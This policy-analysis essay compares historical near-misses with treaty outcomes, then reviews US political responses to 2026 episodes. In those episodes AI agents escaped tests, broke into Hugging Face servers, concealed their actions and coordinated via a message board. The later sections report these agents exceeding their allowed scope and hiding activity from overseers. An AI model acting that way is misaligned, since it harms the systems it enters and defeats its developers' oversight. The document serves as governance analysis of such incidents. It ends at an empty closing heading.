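The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island released very little radiation and killed nobody, but around 140,000 people left the area. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics that has studied when alarming events lead to international agreements, attributes their fear partly to conflicting official statements. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident and a cover-up, had also opened 12 days before the accident.

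Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant who worked on the Three Mile Island crisis, writes that the nuclear industry treated it as a false alarm, while the public saw a serious accident that had already happened. Industry spokespeople say it shows how safe nuclear power really is. Sandman suspects most safety professionals would call it a near miss. The industry had a respectable argument for its view. The American Nuclear Society's *What Did We Learn From Three Mile Island?* lists the early adoption of "defense-in-depth", or several layers of protection, among the best decisions anyone made before the accident.

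President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It found that the radiation would have a negligible effect on health and that the main harm was mental stress. But it also found the safeguards inadequate. In a passage quoted in Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, it warned that unless parts of the industry and its regulator changed fundamentally, they would "totally destroy public confidence" and so end nuclear power as a usable source of energy. The regulator's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reached many of the same conclusions, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*.

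The remedies after Three Mile Island were national. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes how the US government introduced stricter inspections, new training standards and a different licensing procedure between 1979 and 1985. Devanney complains that the inquiries called for fundamental change but then recommended too little, such as replacing the regulator's commissioners with a single administrator and moving its staff into one building.

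Other governments paid attention but did not ask for a treaty. France and the Netherlands sent observers, and the US State Department shared the regulator's reports with countries that were considering nuclear power, including Ireland and Venezuela. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, reviewed its safety standards but left them voluntary. In 1982 it began sending teams of experts to review how safely plants operated, but only at the host country's request.

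### SARS

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) first appeared in southern China in November 2002. Fleck's *How SARS changed the world in less than six months* traces the global outbreak to a doctor from Guangdong province who spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel in February 2003 and infected at least 16 other guests. The disease reached 30 countries and areas, infected 8,439 people and killed 812. Doctors had no vaccine or cure, so they stopped it by finding and isolating cases quickly. On 5 July the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that every known chain of transmission had ended, just over four months after the virus began to spread internationally.

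The WHO gave both a reassuring and an alarming account of this success within three weeks. On 17 June its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, told a meeting in Kuala Lumpur, "We have seen SARS stopped dead in its tracks," according to PBS NewsHour's *World Health Officials Declare SARS Contained, Lift Taiwan Travel Warning* (2003). On 26 June the WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) gave five reasons why a second outbreak would do less damage:

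- Health systems had shown that they could move quickly to high alert.
- The known control measures had worked.
- Research would probably produce better tests.
- Governments had given the WHO more power to issue warnings.
- No country was now likely to conceal cases.

On 5 July Brundtland called SARS a warning. According to the U.S. Embassy in Tokyo's *U.N. Health Agency Says SARS is Contained Worldwide* (2003), she said that public health protections had "held, but just barely", and that the world might be less lucky next time. The WHO added that the extraordinary measures used to contain SARS were "difficult to sustain over time".

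The two accounts are compatible, because in June the WHO was predicting what would happen if SARS returned, while in July Brundtland was thinking about any new infection. She also had a practical reason to sound worried, since she was asking governments to spend more on hospitals and disease surveillance. Fleck reports that some critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the threat and damaging economies, particularly Toronto's.

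On 23 May 2005, less than 23 months after the WHO announced that SARS had been contained, its member states adopted a revised version of the International Health Regulations, which are binding. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) explains the new duties. A government must assess a suspicious event within 48 hours and, if it may be an international emergency, notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. Governments must report even a single case of SARS. The WHO may also use information from non-government sources, which the old regulations did not allow.

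These rules addressed the most obvious failure of 2003. China had understated its outbreak and did not let WHO experts into Guangdong until 3 April, after two months of growing international pressure. The old regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they had not required China to report SARS.

The WHO had been working on the revision since 1995, before SARS. *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity* reports that SARS made finishing it more urgent. Avian influenza also contributed, according to CIDRAP's *WHO updates rules to prevent spread of disease* (2005). SARS probably made the agreement come sooner and go further, but nobody can say how long it would have taken otherwise.

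The regulations also had weaknesses. Baker and Fidler warned that governments might still hide outbreaks for fear of losing trade and tourism, as they had under the old rules. States had until 2012, with possible extensions to 2016, to build the required surveillance systems, and the regulations set aside no WHO money to help them.

### The Cuban Missile Crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a useful comparison because the US and Soviet governments came close to a war that neither wanted and then stopped. It was not an accident, since the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba deliberately. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them.

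President Kennedy used the relief at the end of the Cuban missile crisis to press for disarmament, though he could have argued that existing arrangements were sufficient because diplomacy and the fear of retaliation had just prevented a war. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange, he wrote to Khrushchev that day that "as we step back from danger" they might make real progress on disarmament, and proposed giving priority to the spread of nuclear weapons and a ban on nuclear tests. In his public *Statement by President Kennedy on Receipt of Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962), he spoke of the "compelling necessity for ending the arms race".

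Two agreements followed the Cuban Missile Crisis within ten months. On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which took effect the same day and set up a direct communications link for emergencies, usually known as the hotline. During the crisis some messages between the two leaders had taken hours to send, decode and translate. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* calls it "no coincidence" that the agreement came so soon afterwards. In August the two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left underground tests legal because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

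Diplomats had been working on both a hotline and a test ban before the Cuban missile crisis. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, dates the hotline discussions to 1954, when the Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union proposed better communications between heads of government on 16 July 1962, three months before the crisis, but only as part of a much larger disarmament plan. In December the United States followed with a working paper on the subject for the disarmament committee in Geneva. Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958. After the crisis the two governments agreed on the parts that were easiest to accept and left the rest of the disarmament plan unresolved.

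### Chernobyl and Fukushima

When reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, Soviet officials tried to conceal it. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it to, and then claimed the situation was under control. By then fallout had spread across Europe, and the Soviet authorities eventually moved more than 300,000 people from their homes. They gave a full account only in late August, at a meeting in Vienna.

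Member states of the IAEA adopted two conventions on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a state to report the time, place and nature of an accident that may send dangerous radiation across a border. The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* requires states to tell the agency which experts and equipment they could offer, but each state decides whether to help. The notification convention took effect about a month later because it needed the consent of only three states.

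Neither convention governs how safely a state runs its reactors. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which does, only in 1994.

At Fukushima in March 2011, a tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The accident is rated 7, the maximum on the international scale and the same as Chernobyl. Ministers who met in Vienna that June called for stronger nuclear safety worldwide, but the result was a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but in 2015 the parties agreed only on a non-binding declaration.

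The rating exaggerates how alike the two accidents were, since by common estimates Fukushima released about a tenth as much radiation as Chernobyl, and the wind carried most of it over the Pacific. Disease outbreaks suggest more clearly that severity alone does not decide whether an agreement follows. The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people, many times the toll of SARS, but The Option Space notes that the epidemic led to calls for better coordination and no new binding agreement.

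| Event | Did people contain it? | How officials described it | What followed, and how soon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes; very little radiation escaped | Little harm, but inadequate regulation | No binding agreement |
| SARS, 2003 | Yes, in just over four months | Stopped, "but just barely" | Binding health regulations in under 23 months |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | Yes, by negotiation | A step back from danger | Hotline in under eight months; test ban treaty in just over nine |
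| Chernobyl, 1986 | Not before fallout crossed Europe | Under control, according to Soviet officials at first | Two binding conventions in five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Not before a large release | A reason to strengthen safety worldwide | Non-binding action plan within about six months |

### Why the contained cases diverged

Officials sounded alarmed after all three contained events, so their tone does not explain why only two led to international agreements. The Kemeny commission's criticism was as severe as anything Brundtland said about SARS, but it led to reform only within the United States because it found fault with an American regulator.

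It mattered more whether the danger crossed a border. Air travellers carried SARS to every inhabited continent, and a nuclear war over Cuba would have affected almost everyone. No general treaty obliged a state to warn its neighbours about a nuclear accident when Three Mile Island happened in 1979 or when Chernobyl happened in 1986. The radiation from Three Mile Island barely left the site, so no neighbouring country had reason to notice this gap. Chernobyl made it obvious because the Swedes learned about the accident from their own instruments.

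Existing institutions made agreement faster. The WHO's constitution allows its assembly to adopt regulations on the spread of disease (Hardiman 2012, *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*). These regulations bind every member state that does not opt out by a deadline, so governments avoid the slow process of joining a treaty one by one. After the missile crisis, the US and Soviet governments could continue negotiating in the disarmament committee in Geneva. After Chernobyl, the IAEA already had technical experts and treaty drafters on its staff, and the Soviet Union was already a member. *The Option Space* argues that governments probably could not have adopted two conventions in five months without the IAEA. Negotiations on the Law of the Sea took nine years, and even the Mine Ban Treaty, which its supporters deliberately hurried, took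 14 months.

But the IAEA also existed in 1979, and after Three Mile Island it produced only voluntary standards and advice. An existing institution can write a treaty quickly, but only once governments want one.

The events also differed in how people contained them. At Three Mile Island, the plant's operators and its physical barriers kept the radiation in, without help from any foreign government. Anyone reassured by this had a reason to leave nuclear safety to each country. During the SARS outbreak, laboratories in several countries worked together to identify the virus within a month, the WHO issued global alerts, and governments isolated infected travellers. In May 2003, before the outbreak was over, the WHO's member states approved a resolution that acknowledged "intensive regional and global collaboration", according to Medindia's *Key step forward on International Health Rules*.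 A government reassured by the containment of SARS could therefore want to turn that collaboration into law. In its bulletin of 26 June, the WHO cited its own new powers as a reason for optimism.

Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could have ended the Cuban missile crisis alone, just as no country could have ended SARS alone. The hotline gave the two leaders a faster way to communicate, which had been difficult during the crisis.

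A contained accident can reassure people without weakening the case for an agreement, depending on what they think contained it. People who credit one country's engineers have little reason to involve other countries, while people who credit international cooperation can see its success as a reason to make it permanent.

The evidence that cooperative containment leads to agreements is thin, however. SARS and the missile crisis both involved danger across borders and cooperative containment, while Three Mile Island involved neither, so these cases can't show which factor mattered more. Chernobyl suggests that cooperation isn't necessary, because Soviet crews did nearly all the work of stopping the release and two conventions followed anyway. At most, cooperation may help explain how a successful containment can lead to a treaty, since the reasons a disaster would lead to one are more obvious.

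The hotline, the Early Notification Convention and the health regulations mainly oblige governments to share information, and the Assistance Convention organises help after an accident. None of the four prohibits the activity that caused the danger. The Limited Test Ban Treaty did restrict what states could do, but it did not restrict placing missiles in other countries, which had caused the Cuban missile crisis. Governments seem to find it easier to promise to share information after a scare than to give up something they value.

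### How Three Mile Island mattered seven years later

Three Mile Island eventually had an international effect because the US nuclear industry created an institution that others could copy. In December 1979, within nine months of the accident, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which set standards, inspected plants and tracked their performance. Members saw one another's results, so operators who ran a plant badly were embarrassed in front of their peers. The Option Space describes this arrangement as neither pure self-regulation nor ordinary government regulation.

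In 1989, after Chernobyl, plant operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. It drew directly on INPO, with evaluations by staff from other plants, shared performance data and common standards. Membership was voluntary, so this was not a binding agreement, but the association dealt with the day-to-day running of reactors, which the two conventions of 1986 did not.

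The IAEA's work after 1979 probably also helped. In 1984 and 1985 it issued voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance and on reporting accidents that could affect other countries. The two conventions covered the same subjects, so the drafters in 1986 could work from these guidelines.

A contained accident can therefore prepare governments and companies for a later one even if no treaty follows, but only if people build institutions in response. They did so in this case because the commission, the regulator and much of the industry treated an accident that killed nobody as a serious failure. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's own trade association, credits INPO with steady improvement in how American plants perform, though stricter regulation over the same period must have contributed too.

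The Option Space suggests that the hotline and test ban agreed after the Cuban missile crisis provided the framework for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first agreements limiting strategic weapons, in 1972. This is plausible, though the two governments had other reasons to negotiate by then, including the growing cost of the arms race.

### Five conditions for a treaty

From its historical cases, The Option Space concludes that a warning shot is more likely to lead to an international agreement when five conditions are already in place:

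- An established body has the expertise and diplomatic standing to bring governments together.
- The evidence clearly shows what caused the event.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Political incentives favour cooperation.
- Technical or policy solutions are ready to use.

The last two resemble the politics and policy streams in Kingdon's account of policy windows. The study's best example of ready solutions comes from the effort to protect the ozone layer. Scientists proposed in 1974 that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the layer, and industry resisted regulation for a decade. When researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, a United Nations body had already done preparatory work for a treaty, and DuPont, a leading CFC manufacturer, had developed profitable substitutes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

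The conditions also fit SARS and the missile crisis fairly well, though the study discusses both only briefly. The missile crisis suggests one change to the conditions, because it spread danger across borders but did little direct harm. A clear cause matters less than the conditions imply, since scientists were still arguing about what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. COVID-19 failed two conditions because its origin was disputed and relations between the United States and China were hostile. Governments still adopted a binding Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but it took more than three years to negotiate and has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States did not join.

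Fukushima and Ebola suggest that existing law must also have an obvious gap for an accident to lead to an international agreement. By 2011 the conventions on notification, assistance and nuclear safety were in force, and by 2014 so were the revised health regulations. Alarmed governments could say that states needed to follow the existing rules better, which was harder to say before Chernobyl and SARS.

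The study describes its conditions as "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model" and acknowledges that they overlap. It examines four events in detail: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 possible combinations, so four events can't show which conditions are necessary. Some of the conditions are also hard to judge without knowing the outcome. Once governments have signed a treaty, anyone can find signs that their incentives had aligned. If they hadn't signed, the same person would probably have found signs of conflict.

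A larger problem is that the study chose well-documented events that people often mention in discussions of AI governance, and events that led to treaties are more likely to be famous. Suppose that four of a hundred contained accidents led to treaties, and that people remember those four and four of the other 96. Somebody who studied only the remembered accidents would conclude that half of contained accidents lead to a treaty, when the true figure is 4%. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, for example, led to no international agreement, and few people outside the industry remember it.

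Governments have also signed treaties before a major disaster happened, including the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967.

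## How did United States officials read the 2026 episodes?

Members of Congress from both parties cited the break-in at Hugging Face as proof that AI companies' safeguards had failed. President Trump and his senior officials mostly cited competition with China, the companies' legal liability, and disbelief that AI could ever threaten humanity. In September Trump, Vice President J D Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson all gave reasons to be wary of new rules. In their widely reported remarks, none of them argued that stopping the agents showed the safeguards worked. Another official may have made that argument less publicly, but the administration did not rest its public case on it.

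### Worries that came before July

The administration had begun to worry about AI before any agent entered Hugging Face. Trump started his second term by ordering officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI. But in spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and Bessent met the heads of the big banks to discuss it.

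Officials then spent months preparing an executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. According to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*, the White House adviser David Sacks persuaded Trump in a last-minute call in May to scrap it. The decision surprised and displeased Bessent, who feared that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system. Sacks has argued that rules would slow American companies in their race with Chinese ones.

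Trump issued an order on AI security on 2 June and a national security memorandum four days later. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the two as a shift towards a more cautious, custodial stance. Both came before the July break-in, so they can't have been a response to it. Bessent, who feared for the banks, and Sacks, who feared China, were also already arguing.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Two days later a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's top technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Kratsios could be monitoring it whether he was reassured or alarmed, and the official gave no reason, so the statement fits none of the three classes.

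Within two weeks of the disclosure, Trump said he was looking at controls on AI. This is the closest he came to treating the episodes as alarming, but The Korea Times only paraphrases the remark. In June the administration had said it would ask developers to submit models with advanced hacking abilities for government tests before releasing them. These tests were voluntary, and in early August the administration still hadn't explained how they would work.

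### Disbelief and rivalry

By mid-September the episode looked worse than it had in July. METR had published its findings on the 700 agents that took part in the attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had cited the attack in an essay calling for slower development and worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him.

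Trump responded on 14 September in a series of social media posts. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that he called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX" and said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, quotes the posts at length in *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026), including the line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He told a technology conference by phone that "the robots will not be taking over". He conceded that "we have to be careful" but said this didn't mean stopping an industry.

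Trump argues from disbelief and rivalry in these posts, so they belong in the third class. The posts that the two outlets quote don't mention Hugging Face or how the attack ended. Trump could have posted the same words if the defenders had taken another week to shut the agents out.

One of Trump's claims resembles the reassuring reading. He wrote that his administration had already "stopped AI 'people' from doing bad, or potentially bad, 'things'", and gave Amodei as his example. RedState's *Trump* (2026) connects this with June, when the administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models on national security grounds. Trump also wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. He argues that the government needs no new rules because it has already stopped something. But it had stopped a company from offering its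 products abroad, which is poor evidence that anybody can stop an agent that the company itself has failed to notice.

Vance and Johnson gave similar reasons in milder language. Vance told reporters that Americans shouldn't be "scared of anything". He said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it smartly, and he warned of an arms race with China. Johnson expected a discussion of what role, if any, the government should have in keeping AI safe. But he worried about "red tape and hyper regulation" and called losing America's competitive edge a national security concern.

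Officials were partly reacting to who was raising the alarm. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt "a little bit like a bit of a Trojan horse". In framing contests, a company usually has a reason to play down its own accident, but OpenAI and Anthropic described their agents as a warning, and officials treated the warning as a sales pitch or a trap. Officials who distrust the companies can stay calm without having a view on whether the safeguards worked.

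### Liability instead of rules

Bessent took the break-in more seriously than Trump did in his posts. On 15 September he told the House Financial Services Committee that holding developers legally responsible for their products would do more for safety than anything else. He urged Congress not to give AI companies an exemption, which he said they were asking for. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* suggests that this overstated the request. Amodei had asked in his essay for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations between companies, which is very different from immunity when an agent causes damage. However, OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI.

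Six days later, Bessent said more bluntly on television that OpenAI's management was to blame for the Hugging Face episode, "not a bunch of agents", according to Blaze Media's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026). He said that AI companies could slow down whenever they wanted to, and that those whose agents break out should face legal consequences. Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (2026) quotes him in its headline as telling them "We cannot absolve you of responsibility".

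His remarks fall partly into two classes. He accepted that OpenAI had failed, as the alarmed minister in the grid example would. But he concluded that courts should punish such failures, which in his view made new safety rules unnecessary. He also warned that big companies would use such rules to shut out competitors.

Liability could change how companies behave. The model of two racing AI developers in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives it as an example of a measure that would make rushing less attractive. Three problems limit it here:

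- The law may not reach these cases. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports experts' doubts that existing American law covers rogue agents.
- A victim can sue only if somebody works out whose agent it was. Hugging Face knew about the attack for days before OpenAI identified its own agents, and the Australian government waited twelve weeks to hear about the Medicare portal.
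- Damages depend on harm, and a contained episode does little. Two weeks of repairs at Hugging Face would cost OpenAI very little compared with what it spends on a new model. After a catastrophe of the kind Amodei fears, there might be nobody left to collect.

Bessent also came closer than any other senior official to making a reassuring remark. Asked at the hearing about the aftermath of Hugging Face, he said the administration had been meeting AI companies and the financial industry, and he praised the largest banks for "very good cybersecurity resilience". The July agents never tested that safeguard, since they didn't attack a bank, and his praise covered only the largest banks. The Treasury was trying to pass on what those banks had learned to other industries through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, which it oversees with the government's cybersecurity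 agency.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, where they signed what he called a "constitution" for policing themselves. The Associated Press described commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Johnson called the commitments "voluntary on behalf of the industry", according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). When a reporter asked whether the agreement was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding.

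Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had explained that morning that the administration wanted to avoid a "top-down regulatory regime" that would slow innovation, according to a recording described in MeriTalk's *Cairncross*. He also said that AI models were mostly exposing security problems that people had neglected for decades, such as obsolete devices. That is partly true of the 2026 episodes, since ordinary weaknesses let several of the agents in, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's agents were looking for weaknesses in another company's servers.

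The Accord provides for external auditors, which is hard to reconcile with Trump calling the danger a "hoax". One explanation is that he separated two risks. His posts were about AI taking over the world, and he could dismiss that while accepting that agents sometimes break into computers. Another is that a voluntary agreement let him respond to public discontent over AI without admitting he had been wrong. In a University of Massachusetts poll, 57% of Americans said he had handled AI poorly and 23% said he had handled it well.

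### The task force on incident reporting

In early October, Trump's government set up an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*. Its report is therefore due in mid-February 2027.

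The task force met on 12 November to discuss how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks carried out with AI. Emil Michael, its vice chair and the Defense Department's technology lead, described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The group also considered ways for companies to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. This is in tension with Bessent's argument, since a company that expects lawsuits has a reason not to report attacks.

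IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* presents the meeting as a contradiction of Trump's September remarks. It was at least a change of emphasis, though an official who thinks takeover is a fantasy could still have attended in good conscience. The advisers' discussion of how to find out about episodes is more telling, because they would have had little reason to discuss this if they thought the known episodes showed that everything works.

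The meeting produced no decisions or timetable, and the government's statement didn't say whether reporting would be voluntary, according to Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026). Reporting by developers probably matters more than reporting by victims. Google knew by July about the Gemini intrusions of May but didn't tell the public until September, so a voluntary standard would have depended on the same judgement that kept Google silent. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December.

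### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress's first proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, came two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

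Lieu and Moran saw the episodes as cause for alarm. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports Lieu's warning that the most capable systems could escape control, do great damage and "even resist human intervention", and describes the bill as a direct response to the recent incidents. Lieu also cited Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, so the break-in was not his only reason. Moran stressed that AI should keep advancing and that the point was to keep humans able to control it.

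Rep. Ted Lieu's bill may not cover the episode that prompted it, in which agents escaped from a test. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The Anthropic and Gemini intrusions also began in tests, the model in the Medicare episode was still in training, and Trajectory Labs' agents were part of an experiment. Unless the sponsors change the definitions, the bill would probably apply to none of the five episodes in which agents acted.

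A kill switch also provides a safeguard that mostly worked in 2026. OpenAI could shut its agents down, and did so on the day it decided to. It had trouble noticing and understanding what they were doing, so the duty to report incidents, had it applied, might have helped more than the switch.

*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, calls the bill a possible knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. It quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who says the episode was "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". This is a different reason for calm about the Hugging Face episode, since it denies that anything escaped control. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence that agents concealed what they were doing, and OpenAI had asked them to solve test problems, not to enter another company's servers. Thierer's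 practical objections to the bill are stronger. He doubts that the government could act quickly enough to stop an intrusion, and he expects companies to do the legal minimum instead of competing on safety.

### Investigations

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation of OpenAI on 9 September. In a letter to Altman he asked 16 questions, including why OpenAI had let its tests continue and what other incidents it had had since its founding. In the letter's central passage, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), Hawley was alarmed by the agents' collusion, but he was more alarmed by evidence that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and carried on.

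Hawley's complaint that people saw a warning and didn't act is the most precise version of the alarmed reading, because it identifies the safeguard that failed. He relied on METR's investigation, which MeriTalk notes did not establish when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. He has better support in OpenAI's own report, according to which staff saw agents using the message board on 27 June and let the run continue.

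Hawley's reaction was also predictable. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had written a bill on loss of control before 2026, and it defined the term broadly enough to include most of that year's episodes.

Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, separately asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the risks of OpenAI's models. In the House, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had already asked OpenAI to send internal logs of the break-in by 24 August. OpenAI sent some of them a week late. Casar complained that letting "hand-picked investigators" in for six supervised days was no substitute for public release.

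Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) described Hawley's investigation as a mild concession to public anger, not a step towards regulation. Its main evidence was that most AI bills never get a committee vote. Congress's record so far supports this view. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, and Congress did little to act on the recommendation.

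The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, notes that this was one day after the companies promised to police themselves. The agency had opened the inquiry in the summer, before the Accord, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

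In October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents and safeguards, along with some of their marketing. It also planned to question their top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing is relevant because deceiving consumers is already illegal, so the FTC can act without a new AI law if a company tells customers that its agents are secure when its staff know otherwise. That would partly support Trump's claim that the government already has power over these companies.

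*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency had not said by 1 October whether it had found any violation. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on Trump's task force, so one of the president's advisers was leading an investigation into incidents arising from a technology whose dangers the president had called a hoax. Eight state attorneys general went further and sued OpenAI in October for violating consumer protection laws.

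### Critics of the White House in both parties

Trump's critics accused him of being too close to the AI companies, not of trusting the safeguards too much. Steve Bannon, his former adviser, told Reuters that the relationship between companies and officials was "too cozy". Bannon, who calls himself an opponent of the administrative state, still wanted at least a rudimentary regulator for AI. Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, said the industry had built "a moat around the White House". Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, said Trump was absent because he thought the billionaires who own AI companies were on his side.

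The Korea Times reports that technology companies and their executives gave more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and an allied political committee. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the committee $25 million in 2025. We can't tell from the donations why Trump said what he said, and he also had other reasons to favour the industry, such as economic growth. But critics on the right and left, who had every incentive to attack the weakest argument they heard, did not attack the claim that the agents had been stopped, presumably because they hadn't heard the White House make it.

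Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, went furthest. In September he announced a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. He cited the Hugging Face breach and said company leaders admit the technology "is escaping their control". Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Casar would sponsor the House version. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison.

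### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November and will set the agenda when their majorities take over in January 2027. As of early December, the elections had not changed any law.

| Measure | Position by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| White House Accord | Signed, with no legal force |
| AI task force | Report due in mid-February 2027; no reporting duty announced |
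| FTC inquiry | Demands for documents sent in October; no violation announced at the start of that month |
| Hawley's investigation | Answers due on 1 October; Hawley loses the chair in January |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced; sponsors still revising its effect on state laws |

Lieu gained most directly when House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, making him the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. He wants Congress to pass his bill before it adjourns on 3 January; otherwise, he will have to introduce it again. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had answered Trump's posts in September by calling the danger "very real".

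Democrats still have to agree on what to pass, and Trump can veto whatever passes. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would set national rules for advanced AI, but as introduced it would stop states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reporting. Lieu rejects any federal bill that limits states like this. In November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stronger laws, though no bill text had followed by the end of the month. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft, so like the executive orders it began before the break-in.

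The new majority's sense of urgency may come more from recent outages at banks, airlines and Microsoft than from rogue AI episodes. Moira Bergin, a senior Democratic aide on the House Homeland Security Committee, spoke about the outages on 2 December. People had slept in airports for a weekend, and she said members felt pressure to respond "whatever the cause", according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*. On the same day the transportation secretary blamed a badly configured router for the grounding of flights. The Wall Street Journal attributes the wider run of outages to patches for flaws that AI had found, in an article that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Neither explanation involves a rogue agent. The near-miss experiments would lead one to expect the outages to create more urgency, since voters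 could see stranded passengers but not stolen credentials.

### Did stopping the agents reassure officials?

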